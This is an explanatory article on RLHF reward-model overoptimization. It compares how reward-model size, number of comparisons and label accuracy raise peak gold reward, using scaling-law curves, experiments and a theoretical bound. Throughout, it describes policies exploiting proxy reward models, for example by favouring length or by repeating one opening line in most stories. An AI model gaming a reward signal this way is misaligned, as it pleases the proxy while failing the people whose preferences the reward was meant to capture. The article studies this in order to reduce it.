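# Reward-model size, number of comparisons and label quality: which raises peak true reward most for the money

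## The three inputs and what peak gold reward measures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers begin with a model that can already follow instructions. They collect comparisons, each with one prompt, two responses and a label that marks the better response. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second language model that gives any response a numerical score. Then they optimize the first model, called the policy, for high scores. People judge a limited set of pairs once, and after that the reward model scores every response.

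The score only approximates the judgements behind it. If optimization goes far enough, the score keeps climbing while the true quality of the responses levels off and then falls. Researchers call that last stage overoptimization. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy earns higher scores even on new prompts, but those scores no longer reflect what people wanted.

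A developer who wants a higher peak before that fall can pay for a larger reward model, more comparisons, or more accurate labels. Comparing these options requires defining each one, and the peak, precisely.

### How comparisons become a score

The standard recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. It assigns each item a hidden strength $p$ and sets the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$, and dividing top and bottom by the strength of $i$, turns this into

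$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{with } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $r$ is the score. A one-point lead means a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead means 88%. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it.

To build the reward model, developers take a language model and attach a small output layer that produces one number instead of the next word. Call that number $r_\theta(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and response $y$, with $y_c$ the response the label marks as better and $y_r$ the other one. Training then lowers the average, over all comparisons, of the pairwise logistic loss

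$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

A reward model that gives both responses in a pair the same score has a loss of 0.69 on that pair. The loss falls to 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response one point above the other, and rises to 1.31 if it scores it one point below. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used this loss to train reward models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts.

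### Two ways to optimize against the score

In best-of-n sampling the policy itself never changes. It produces n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one goes to the user. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, print one riddle that shows what can happen as n grows: what is full of holes but still holds water? The best of ten responses was "A sponge". The best of a hundred was a sentence about tornadoes, with a much higher score from the reward model and a much lower one from the larger model that served as the truth. (At 30,000 draws the winner was a passable answer about potholes. Single prompts are erratic, and the curves below describe averages over many.)

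Reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters instead. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more probable, over and over. Most developers subtract a penalty for straying from the starting policy, so the quantity they maximize is

$$r_\theta(x,y) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)},$$

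where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\text{init}}$ the starting one. (Papers usually write β for this weight; it is a different β from the one in the curves below.) Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all but one group of their experiments.

### Parameters, distinct comparisons, label accuracy

A reward model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. It's separate from the size of the policy, which an experimenter can hold fixed.

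The input that matters here is the number of distinct comparisons, so training several times on the same pair doesn't add to it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so their 33,000 prompts would give about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. Those pairs overlap heavily, because if A beats B and B beats C, the ranking already implies that A beats C. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, so they processed each prompt's pairs together instead. Each comparison provides more information in a study that draws one pair per prompt than in one that ranks nine responses.

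Label accuracy is the share of comparisons whose label marks the response that is actually better. Errors can be random or systematic, and the two have different effects. Random errors, or label noise, weaken the signal without biasing it in any direction, so more comparisons can average them out. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) create this kind of noise by mislabelling 25% of a dataset. They do so to imitate human annotators, who they say typically agree with each other on only 60–75% of pairs.

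The rate at which labellers disagree differs from the rate at which they make errors, though. Suppose every pair has a right answer and two labellers each miss it independently with probability ε. They then disagree on a share 2ε(1−ε) of pairs, so a disagreement rate of 25% corresponds to an error rate of about 15% each. On this assumption, flipping 25% of labels to mimic 25% disagreement introduces more errors than either labeller would make. Real labellers may also make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement overstates their accuracy.

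Shared mistakes are systematic errors that recur in one direction, such as favouring longer answers. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier summarization project whose labellers had a different notion of quality from the researchers. The labellers liked the resulting summaries, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. Buying more comparisons from the same labellers under the same instructions would have made the reward model fit the wrong notion of quality more precisely.

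### A gold reward in place of people

Measuring the peak directly would mean asking people to judge responses from each reward model at enough levels of optimization to fit a curve. Each level would need many judgements because the differences between neighbouring levels are small. Stiennon and colleagues did have labellers judge policies optimized to different degrees, but doing this for dozens of reward models would be prohibitively expensive.

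Gao and colleagues used a model as a substitute for human judgement. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the study by Ouyang and colleagues and treated its score as the true reward, called the gold reward. For each prompt, the policy generated two responses, and the one with the higher gold reward was labelled as preferred. They made 100,000 of these comparisons, kept a tenth for testing, and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. The score from one of these smaller models is the proxy reward, which the policy or the best-of-n selection maximizes. Measuring the gold reward of any response, at any stage, then only requires running the gold model.

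The gold model should be much larger than the proxies. Coste and colleagues say this imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a network of limited capacity to capture.

Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as better, so their labels contain no errors. Their experiments can compare model size with the number of comparisons, but they don't show how label errors affect peak gold reward unless someone corrupts the labels on purpose, as Coste and colleagues did. Systematic error is even harder to detect in this setup. If the gold model overrates long answers, then long answers are good by definition, and the peak measures how well the policy satisfies a biased judge. Gao and colleagues name this gap between labels and human intent as the main limitation of their work. They also warn that results might not carry over to real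 labels because reward models are substantially correlated with one another, so a proxy may resemble the gold model more than it would resemble a person.

Still, peak gold reward depends on how well the reward model scores responses unlike those it was trained on, because optimization moves the policy towards such responses. The cheaper and more common test is held-out accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons on which the reward model agrees with the label. Those comparisons usually involve responses much like the training ones.

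### Measuring how far the policy has moved

The horizontal axis in these studies is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the optimized policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response has become. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. People often call it a distance, although, as Lambert notes, it lacks the formal properties of one. Gao and colleagues treat it as a squared distance and write their curves in terms of $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$.

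For best-of-n there is a formula, and it takes only a few lines to derive. Rank all possible responses by proxy reward and let $u$, between 0 and 1, be a response's position in that ranking. A single draw is uniform in $u$. The highest of n draws has density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence between the two is

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Ten draws give 1.4 nats, a thousand give 5.9, and 60,000 give 10. Distance by this route becomes expensive very quickly.

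The derivation assumes that the n responses are all different. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula, which many papers had used as an equality, is in general an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, where the true divergence can never exceed log 2 (about 0.69 nats) but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The bound is close when each response is so improbable that the n draws rarely include repeats, which is plausible for long answers and doubtful for one-word ones. Mroueh derives the same bound differently in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024).

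Reinforcement learning has no such formula, so experimenters estimate the divergence from samples. It also moves much further in KL than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimization, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the two methods. A peak at $d = 5$ under reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily come after more optimization than a peak at $d = 3$ under best-of-n.

### The two curves and their peaks

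Gao and colleagues fitted gold reward, as a function of $d$, with one curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

Each method has its own α and β, which may depend on the reward model's size and its training data. The authors shift all scores so that the starting policy averages zero, and they also rescale the gold scores to unit variance. Gold reward values therefore can't be compared directly across studies that use different gold models.

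Roughly, α is the rate at which gold reward rises before the proxy's errors start to matter, and β is how strongly those errors reduce gold reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues link β mainly to the proxy's failures on responses unlike its training data. The reinforcement-learning curve has infinite slope at $d = 0$, which can't be right, and they say it probably fails near the origin. They tried alternatives with a finite slope there, but these extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

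The peaks follow from setting each derivative to zero. For best-of-n, $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$, which gives

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning, $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0$, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta d^*.$$

The height of the peak is α²/(4β). In the original paper, the caption of the chart of predicted maximum best-of-n scores instead prints α/(2β), which is the location of the peak.

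### Delaying the peak and raising it

In an invented reinforcement learning example, α = 1 and a purchase lowers β from 0.40 to 0.35.

| $d$ | KL (nats) | Gold reward, β = 0.40 | Gold reward, β = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 (peak) | 2.1 |
| 6.4 | 41 | 1.6 | 2.2 (peak) |
| 10.0 | 100 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

The peak moves from $d = 4.5$ to $6.4$, which doubles the KL divergence at which it occurs, but its height rises only from 1.8 to 2.2. Most of that gain doesn't depend on the peak moving. A developer who bought the better reward model and still stopped at $d = 4.5$ would already reach 2.1.

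With α fixed, a later peak is also higher in this example, and always is under best-of-n. If α changes too, a later peak may not be higher. For example, best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.40 peaks at $d = 1.25$ with a gold reward of 0.625. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.256, the peak moves to $d = 1.56$, but its height is still exactly 0.625. By the KL formula, the developer then needs about thirty draws per prompt instead of twelve to reach the same gold reward. Multiplying both original parameters by 1.2 instead raises the peak gold reward to 0.75 and leaves its position at $d = 1.25$.

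The formulas also show that the peak is more sensitive to α than to β. Under best-of-n, a 1% increase in α raises the peak by about 2%, while a 1% cut in β raises it by about 1%. For the reinforcement-learning curve with α = 1 and β = 0.40, the gains are 2.5% and 1.5%. So a purchase that improves α is worth more than one that cuts β by the same proportion, even if the second moves the peak further out.

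Delaying the peak is still useful, because outside an experiment a developer can't measure gold reward and has to guess where to stop. In the table, continuing to $d = 10$ loses more than half of the peak gold reward when β is 0.40, and about an eighth of it when β is 0.35.

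## Experiments that vary model size and number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published the first of these experiments in October 2022. They used a gold model in place of people, which let them separately vary the reward model's size and the number of comparisons it was trained on, and track gold reward as it rose and then fell.

Gao and colleagues used models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs, and the prompts were the broad mix of instructions that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters and trained on up to 90,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues also trained two smaller proxies but excluded both because their scores were close to chance and did not fit the trend. The size trends therefore apply only to models big enough to learn the task.

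The team chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats). The curve still fit when they later ran the experiment out to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), which was a fairly demanding test. The test of the reinforcement-learning curve was easier because the team already had the long-distance data when they chose its form, though they fitted the curve only to short distances and then extended it to longer ones.

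### Larger reward models at 90,000 comparisons

With the policy and the number of comparisons fixed, both best-of-n coefficients changed roughly linearly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every size, and β fell as the reward model grew.

The reinforcement-learning peak lies at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and has height $\beta d^*$. With α fixed, a 1% cut in β increases $d^*$ by about α/β percent and the peak's height by about α/β − 1 percent. So a larger reward model always increases $d^*$ by a greater proportion than it increases the peak's height.

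The logarithmic trend also means that each tenfold increase in size lowers β by about the same amount. In the invented example with α = 1, cutting β from 0.40 to 0.35 raised the peak from 1.8 to 2.2, and a further cut to 0.30 raises it to 3.1. If the trend continued, each tenfold increase in size would therefore raise the peak by more than the one before. It can't continue indefinitely, because β would reach zero at some finite size and gold reward would then never fall. The data cover a thousandfold range of sizes and stop at half the size of the gold model, so they don't show where the trend changes.

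A later peak also takes more training to reach. Without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues saw KL grow roughly with the square of the number of PPO steps, so $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the steps. In the example, the two cuts move the peak from $d = 4.5$ to $d = 10.3$, and reaching the later peak would take about 2.3 times as many steps. For a developer who stops at $d = 2$, the same cuts would raise gold reward only from 1.4 to 1.6. If these curves are right, a larger reward model is worth much less to someone who optimizes lightly.

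Why would size act on β and leave α alone? Gao and colleagues associate the two coefficients with different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent random noise. Picking the response with the highest proxy reward then partly picks lucky noise. If both quantities are normally distributed, the share of each extra proxy point that is real equals

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

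When the noise and the gold reward have equal variances, half the apparent gain is real. This noise makes the proxy overestimate gold reward, but it can't make gold reward fall, because a higher proxy reward still means a higher gold reward on average. The paper connects this effect with α, or more exactly with the gap between α and the slope of the proxy reward.

They attribute the fall instead to the failures on responses unlike the training data that they link to β. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. In their interpretation, a larger reward model is more reliable when optimization leads the policy to produce responses unlike those in the training data.

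In a run with a 1.2-billion-parameter reward model, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but brought no measurable gain in gold reward. The penalty acted like early stopping, although the authors warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

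### Size in later experiments

The 2022 reward models are small by 2026 standards, and nearly all the experiment's results come from one distribution of prompts. Gao and colleagues mention visually similar results on WebGPT, a question-answering system, but don't show them. Later teams have varied reward-model size under quite different conditions. Larger models have mostly done better, but the teams measured quality too differently for the sizes of the gains to be pooled.

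The closest repetition, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), used even smaller models. It trained reward models of 70 million and 160 million parameters against a 7-billion-parameter gold model and optimized a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO. The larger reward model gave higher gold reward under every procedure it compared, and the gap was widest when it combined several reward models by averaging their scores or taking the lowest. The direction agrees with the 2022 result, but two sizes can't show the shape of a trend.

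Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked at methods that have no separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons directly. It uses the same pairwise logistic loss as a reward model, but the score of a response is

$$\lambda \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)},$$

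so the policy itself acts as an implicit reward model. A smaller λ lets it move further from the starting policy.

The team trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of λ. In place of gold reward, they used the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to those in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as the policies moved away from their starting point. The 1-billion model overoptimized almost at once, whereas the 6.9-billion model overoptimized much less and showed little or no decline under IPO. The reinforcement-learning curve from 2022 fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, although a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about as well as that curve.

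This is weaker evidence about reward models than it may seem, because in DPO the same network is both the policy and the reward model. A larger implicit reward model is therefore also a larger policy, and a more capable policy writes better summaries anyway. The same experiments do support the proposed explanation for β, though. Rafailov and colleagues tested how well response length alone predicted the implicit reward on new prompts, and found that it explained much more of the reward in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones. Small models seem to rely on simple cues, which optimization can push far beyond their training range.

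*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studies creative writing with models nearer to current sizes. Its generative reward models read two stories and write a verdict, A or B, instead of giving each story a number. The team trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on pairs of Reddit stories, counting the higher-voted story as better, and then used it to label nearly 22,000 pairs to train judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They optimized the policies with an online version of DPO, in which the current policy wrote two new stories at each step and the judge chose between them.

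The team measured quality in Elo points, with the gold judge deciding each match. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, peak gold Elo was 1,488 with a 4-billion judge, 1,549 with an 8-billion one and 1,719 with a 14-billion one, so the gains continued even when the judge was larger than the policy. A line fitted across the runs gives 136 points per doubling of judge size. On the usual Elo scale, a 136-point lead means winning about 69% of matches.

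These figures are for judges that answer immediately. Judges that wrote out their reasoning before the verdict also improved with size, but less regularly, and the 8-billion-parameter judge slightly beat the 14-billion one, 1,507 to 1,451. The paper presents the 136 points as a summary of a sparse grid, not as a forecast for the next doubling.

In the run that paired a 4-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 94% of the stories at the peak opened with the same line, so not all of those points reflect better writing.

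A human reader would presumably tire of that quickly, but the gold judge didn't penalize it enough to matter. The record also ends at about step 460, and the six best runs all peaked between steps 420 and 460, so some of them may still have been improving.

Raychev and colleagues also complicate the 2022 finding about policy size. Under a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before judging, their 8-billion policy peaked around step 130 and their 4-billion policy around step 320, while the smaller policies peaked near the end of training. They measured training in steps rather than KL, so this doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, but it suggests that a strong policy can find a judge's weak points sooner.

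### The first 2,000 comparisons

To test the effect of the number of comparisons, Gao and colleagues (2022) fixed the reward model at 12 million parameters and varied its training data under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. More comparisons gave higher gold reward and less overoptimization. But α and β changed less regularly with data than with model size, and they give no formula for how either depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias set out to provide one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026).

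For best-of-n, the team also trained reward models at every combination of size and number of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size had a loss barely better than chance, and optimizing against them achieved little. Above 2,000, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

The larger models didn't pass the threshold much earlier than the small ones, although one might expect a larger model to need fewer examples before it learns anything. Gao and colleagues say in the 2022 version of the paper that this result contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be an artifact of the set-up. Their 2023 conference version keeps the warning about an artifact but drops the remark about internal findings.

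The threshold of 2,000 comparisons may not hold generally. Wolf and colleagues trained reward models on only 1,000 comparisons, and in the later rounds of their experiment, the policies optimized against those models kept a positive gold score even at high KL. They used a different model family and made five passes over the data, so the results aren't strictly comparable. The threshold probably depends on the starting model, the task and how different the two responses in a pair tend to be.

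The full grid comes closest to testing model size directly against data. Ideally, it would show whether tripling the model or tripling the data raises the peak more, starting from, say, a 30-million-parameter model and 10,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues charted the maximum gold reward for every combination but printed no table of values, so the paper gives no exact exchange rate between size and data.

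The reported results support a rougher comparison. Below 2,000 comparisons, even a thousandfold increase in model size achieves very little, so the money is better spent on more comparisons. Above that threshold, adding comparisons and enlarging the model both help, and each makes the other more valuable because larger models gain more from added data. A developer with plenty of comparisons and a tiny reward model is therefore wasting some of the data. Large projects will rarely fall below the threshold, given that InstructGPT's labellers ranked responses to 33,000 prompts. The threshold matters more for specialist work, where each comparison needs an expert.

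Even exact values would not show whether more data or a larger model is the better use of money. A gold model produced the labels in this experiment, and its labels cost almost nothing compared with a person's. A developer may also pay very different amounts to triple the data and to triple the model, even though the two are equal steps on a chart.

### New comparisons and repeated ones

A small dataset also means few training steps, so the threshold might reflect a minimum number of updates that a reward model needs to work, rather than a minimum amount of information. Gao and colleagues tested this by training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times, which gives as many updates as one pass over 8,000. The results below are averages across model sizes.

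| Training data | Held-out loss | Improvement on chance (0.693) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 | 0.009 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 | 0.038 |

The three extra passes over the same pairs didn't change gold reward at all, but the 6,000 extra comparisons raised it substantially. So the reward models were limited by a lack of information rather than a lack of computation.

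The authors chose 2,000 and 8,000 comparisons because performance rises sharply between them. This tests the threshold clearly, but it is also the range where new data helps most. Going from 20,000 comparisons to 80,000 might help much less, and the control doesn't cover that range.

Wolf and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. In each of four training rounds, the latest policy generated new responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and the team trained a new reward model and optimized against it. They tried three ways of using the accumulated data: only the newest comparisons, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all the comparisons pooled.

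Pooling worked best, with the clearest advantage between 50 and 200 nats. The pooled set and the sample both contain responses from several generations of the policy, but the pooled set is up to four times as large. The sample did only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone, so most of the benefit seems to come from the number of comparisons and little from their variety. Repeated prompts also had little effect, since results changed only modestly when the team made sure that each prompt appeared exactly once in the sample.

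All three methods did far better in the fourth round than in the first, in which gold reward turned negative beyond about 200 nats. The newest-only method's improvement can't come from having more comparisons, because its reward model always trained on 1,000. The later comparisons involved responses from policies that had already been optimized, so when a developer collects comparisons can matter as well as how many. The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

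Gao and colleagues had derived a prediction for training in rounds. Suppose that α and β stay the same and that a total distance $d$ divides into $k$ equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model. Each round then contributes $(d/k)\left(\alpha - \beta\log(d/k)\right)$, and the total is

$$R = d\left(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k\right).$$

Using $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to gold reward. In the invented example with β = 0.40, four rounds would raise gold reward at $d = 4.5$ from 1.8 to 4.3. That increase is suspiciously large. The authors expect the formula to fail when the rounds are too short, and each round here would cover a distance of only 1.1, close to the origin, where the curve is unreliable.

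The formula also needs the policy to carry on from where the last round left it. When Wolf and colleagues did this, the policy overoptimized early and didn't recover, and its mean gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Their best results came from sending the policy back to its starting point each time and keeping only the comparisons. (Their rounds were long enough to pass the peak, which the formula assumes a developer would avoid.)

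### Whether equal loss means equal robustness

It may not matter whether a developer pays for a larger reward model or more data if both work by making the reward model more accurate. Gao and colleagues similarly proposed that two reward models with the same held-out loss would be equally robust to optimization, whatever mix of size and data produced that loss.

A lot depends on whether this is true. Write $L(N, M)$ for the held-out loss of a reward model with $N$ parameters and $M$ comparisons. Under the hypothesis, peak gold reward depends on $N$ and $M$ only through $L$. A small increase in size is then worth

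$$\frac{\partial L/\partial N}{\partial L/\partial M}$$

extra comparisons per added parameter, and peak gold reward has dropped out of the calculation. A developer could train a few reward models, measure their loss on held-out comparisons, and pick the cheapest combination that reaches a target, all without optimizing a single policy.

The paper claims only weak evidence for it. It plots held-out loss against gold reward at n = 1,000 and finds the two correlated across model sizes and amounts of data. But n = 1,000 is a fixed amount of optimization, at about $d = 2.4$, and the peak may be elsewhere. Two reward models could have the same gold reward there but different maxima, if one is past its peak and the other has not reached it. For two models to have the same whole curve, they would need the same α and the same β, so adding data would have to change both coefficients together in the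 same way that adding parameters does. The fits for data are too irregular to settle whether it does.

The hypothesis also doesn't cover label accuracy, because the experiment contained no wrong labels. If the same biased labellers had labelled both the training and test sets, a reward model could reach a low loss by copying their bias. In the 2022 design, we can use loss only to compare the effects of model size and number of comparisons.

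Several later results count against a broad version of the idea. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between the accuracy of the implicit reward and the quality of the policy under DPO and SLiC. They found a weak relation under IPO, but it came entirely from larger models doing better on both measures. Among models of the same size it disappeared, and loss predicted policy quality no better than accuracy did. The earlier objection also applies, because the implicit reward model in these methods is also the policy, so its loss changes as the policy changes and doesn't describe a fixed target.

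Raychev and colleagues kept the judge and the policy separate and still found that better agreement with the gold labels did not reliably bring a higher peak. Judges that reasoned first agreed with the labels more often at every size, but judges that answered immediately produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons, by an average of 126 Elo points over all eight. The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format, and the gold judge also answered immediately, so it may have shared some quirks with the apparent winners. A much larger judge compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the immediate-answer side in 42, close to an even split.

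A smaller experiment in the same study avoids most of these problems. The team saved one 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training, as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%, and used each saved version to train a policy. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the final version, which had the same size, format and source of labels. This is only one case, and it concerns accuracy rather than loss. A judge can get more verdicts right and still have a worse loss if it is badly overconfident on the ones it gets wrong.

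*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) offers an explanation for some of these reversals. Accuracy depends only on whether the better response gets the higher score, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are, because the policy learns from differences among its own responses. If a reward model ranks those responses correctly but gives them nearly identical scores, the policy improves very slowly. In experiments with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters, more accurate ones sometimes did worse over a fixed amount of training because their scores varied too little. In some cases, training on a proxy worked better than training on the true reward.

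Best-of-n doesn't have this problem, since it uses only the order of the scores. So the equal-loss hypothesis is most likely to hold under the conditions where Gao and colleagues tested it, with best-of-n, one model family and one training method. It looks doubtful for reinforcement learning. The reward model that gave the highest true reward also differed between policies in the 2025 experiments, and a single held-out loss can't reflect that.

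## A law for the number of comparisons and its test in 2026

In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues proposed the formula for the number of comparisons that the 2022 work lacked. They claim that the gold reward a policy can gain over its starting point grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget, the largest KL divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly, so if the formula is right, a developer who already has a lot of comparisons gets little from buying more.

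### The model behind the formula

The formula comes from a deliberately simple model with a large set of possible responses. Each response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, each response is relevant with probability $p$. The starting policy picks a relevant response without regard to reward, so its average gold reward is μ.

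An annotator then compares $M$ pairs of responses. The choice of pairs can't depend on the rewards or on the prompt that will come later. The optimized policy sees the labels and the prompt, and picks a response. Its gain Δ is its expected gold reward minus μ, and the theorem states that

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

This is an upper limit on what the comparisons can support, and it holds for any policy that uses them. It does not predict how a particular reward model will perform.

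The proof derives the two limits separately. The one from the KL budget uses a standard inequality: the average of any quantity $f$ under a new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the old policy. Take $f = t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the gold reward of the chosen response and $t$ is any positive number. Under the starting policy $R$ is just a normal draw, and the logarithm of the average of $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ is $t^2\sigma^2/2$. So $t\Delta \le K + t^2\sigma^2/2$, or

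$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This limit applies even to a policy chosen with full knowledge of the gold rewards.

The data limit the policy because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. Rewards are independent, so the labels carry no information about any other response, and choosing one that wasn't compared earns μ on average. The policy can raise its expected reward above μ only by choosing a compared response that is also relevant to the prompt. There are at most $2pM$ of these on average, and the policy can't do better than the best one.

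Let $Z$ be that best response's lead over μ, or zero if none of them beats μ. Then $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i-\mu)}$ over the eligible responses, and the average of this is at most $(1+2pM)e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. Taking logarithms (and using Jensen's inequality, by which $e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]} \le \mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}]$) gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

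This is the earlier expression with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, so its minimum is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. It reflects the fact that the best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution lies at most about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean. Increasing $N$ from 100 to 10,000 raises this bound only from 3.0 to 4.3 standard deviations.

A ceiling is more useful if something can get near it. Aouad and colleagues give a construction: take about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair among them. With 20,000 comparisons, that covers 200 responses. The labels then reveal the full ranking, and the policy picks the highest-ranked relevant response that its KL budget allows. For large datasets and budgets, its gain approaches

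$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}.$$

The logarithm of a square root is half the logarithm, so the two bounds eventually differ by a factor of at most √2. But when $p$ is 0.01, $M$ is 300,000 and the KL budget is generous, the bounds are 4.2σ and 2.0σ, which differ by a factor of 2.1. The theory determines the shape of the law better than the amount of reward.

The ceiling is the same when labels are noisy, and Aouad and colleagues prove that the construction still approaches its clean-label gain as the dataset grows, because each response appears in many comparisons and the errors average out. When the noise scale equals σ, however, the proof's allowance for ranking errors exceeds one standard deviation until the number of ranked responses passes roughly $10^{35}$. The allowance is surely loose, but the theorem alone is no reason to expect noise to be harmless at realistic dataset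 sizes.

### Setting the KL budget from the data

In practice, the budget $K$ should grow like $\log(pM)$. If it is smaller, the policy leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused. If it is larger, the data can't support any further gain, and the policy risks exploiting errors in the reward model.

Nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, so the rule can't be used to find the stopping point, only to predict how it should move as comparisons are added. Each doubling of the comparisons adds log 2, about 0.69 nats, to the KL budget, and a tenfold increase adds 2.3 nats. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is close to $\log n - 1$, so the number of draws should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. For example, if quality peaks at 100 draws per prompt with 20,000 comparisons, it should peak at about 400 with 80,000. If the construction's slower rate, $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$, is closer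 to the truth, the peak should move only to about 200.

The law can also be read in terms of the 2022 best-of-n curve, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, whose peak height is $\alpha/2$ times its position $d^*$. If height and position both grow like $\sqrt{\log M}$, then α stays fixed and β falls like $1/\sqrt{\log M}$. More data would then delay the decline without changing the initial rise.

But the theorem doesn't predict a decline in gold reward. In the proof, the reward model scores each response at its expected gold reward given the labels. A policy that maximizes this score earns, on average, exactly the gold reward that the score indicates, so a larger KL budget can't lower its average gold reward. The formula explains why gains stop, but the later decline comes from errors in real reward models that the proof leaves out.

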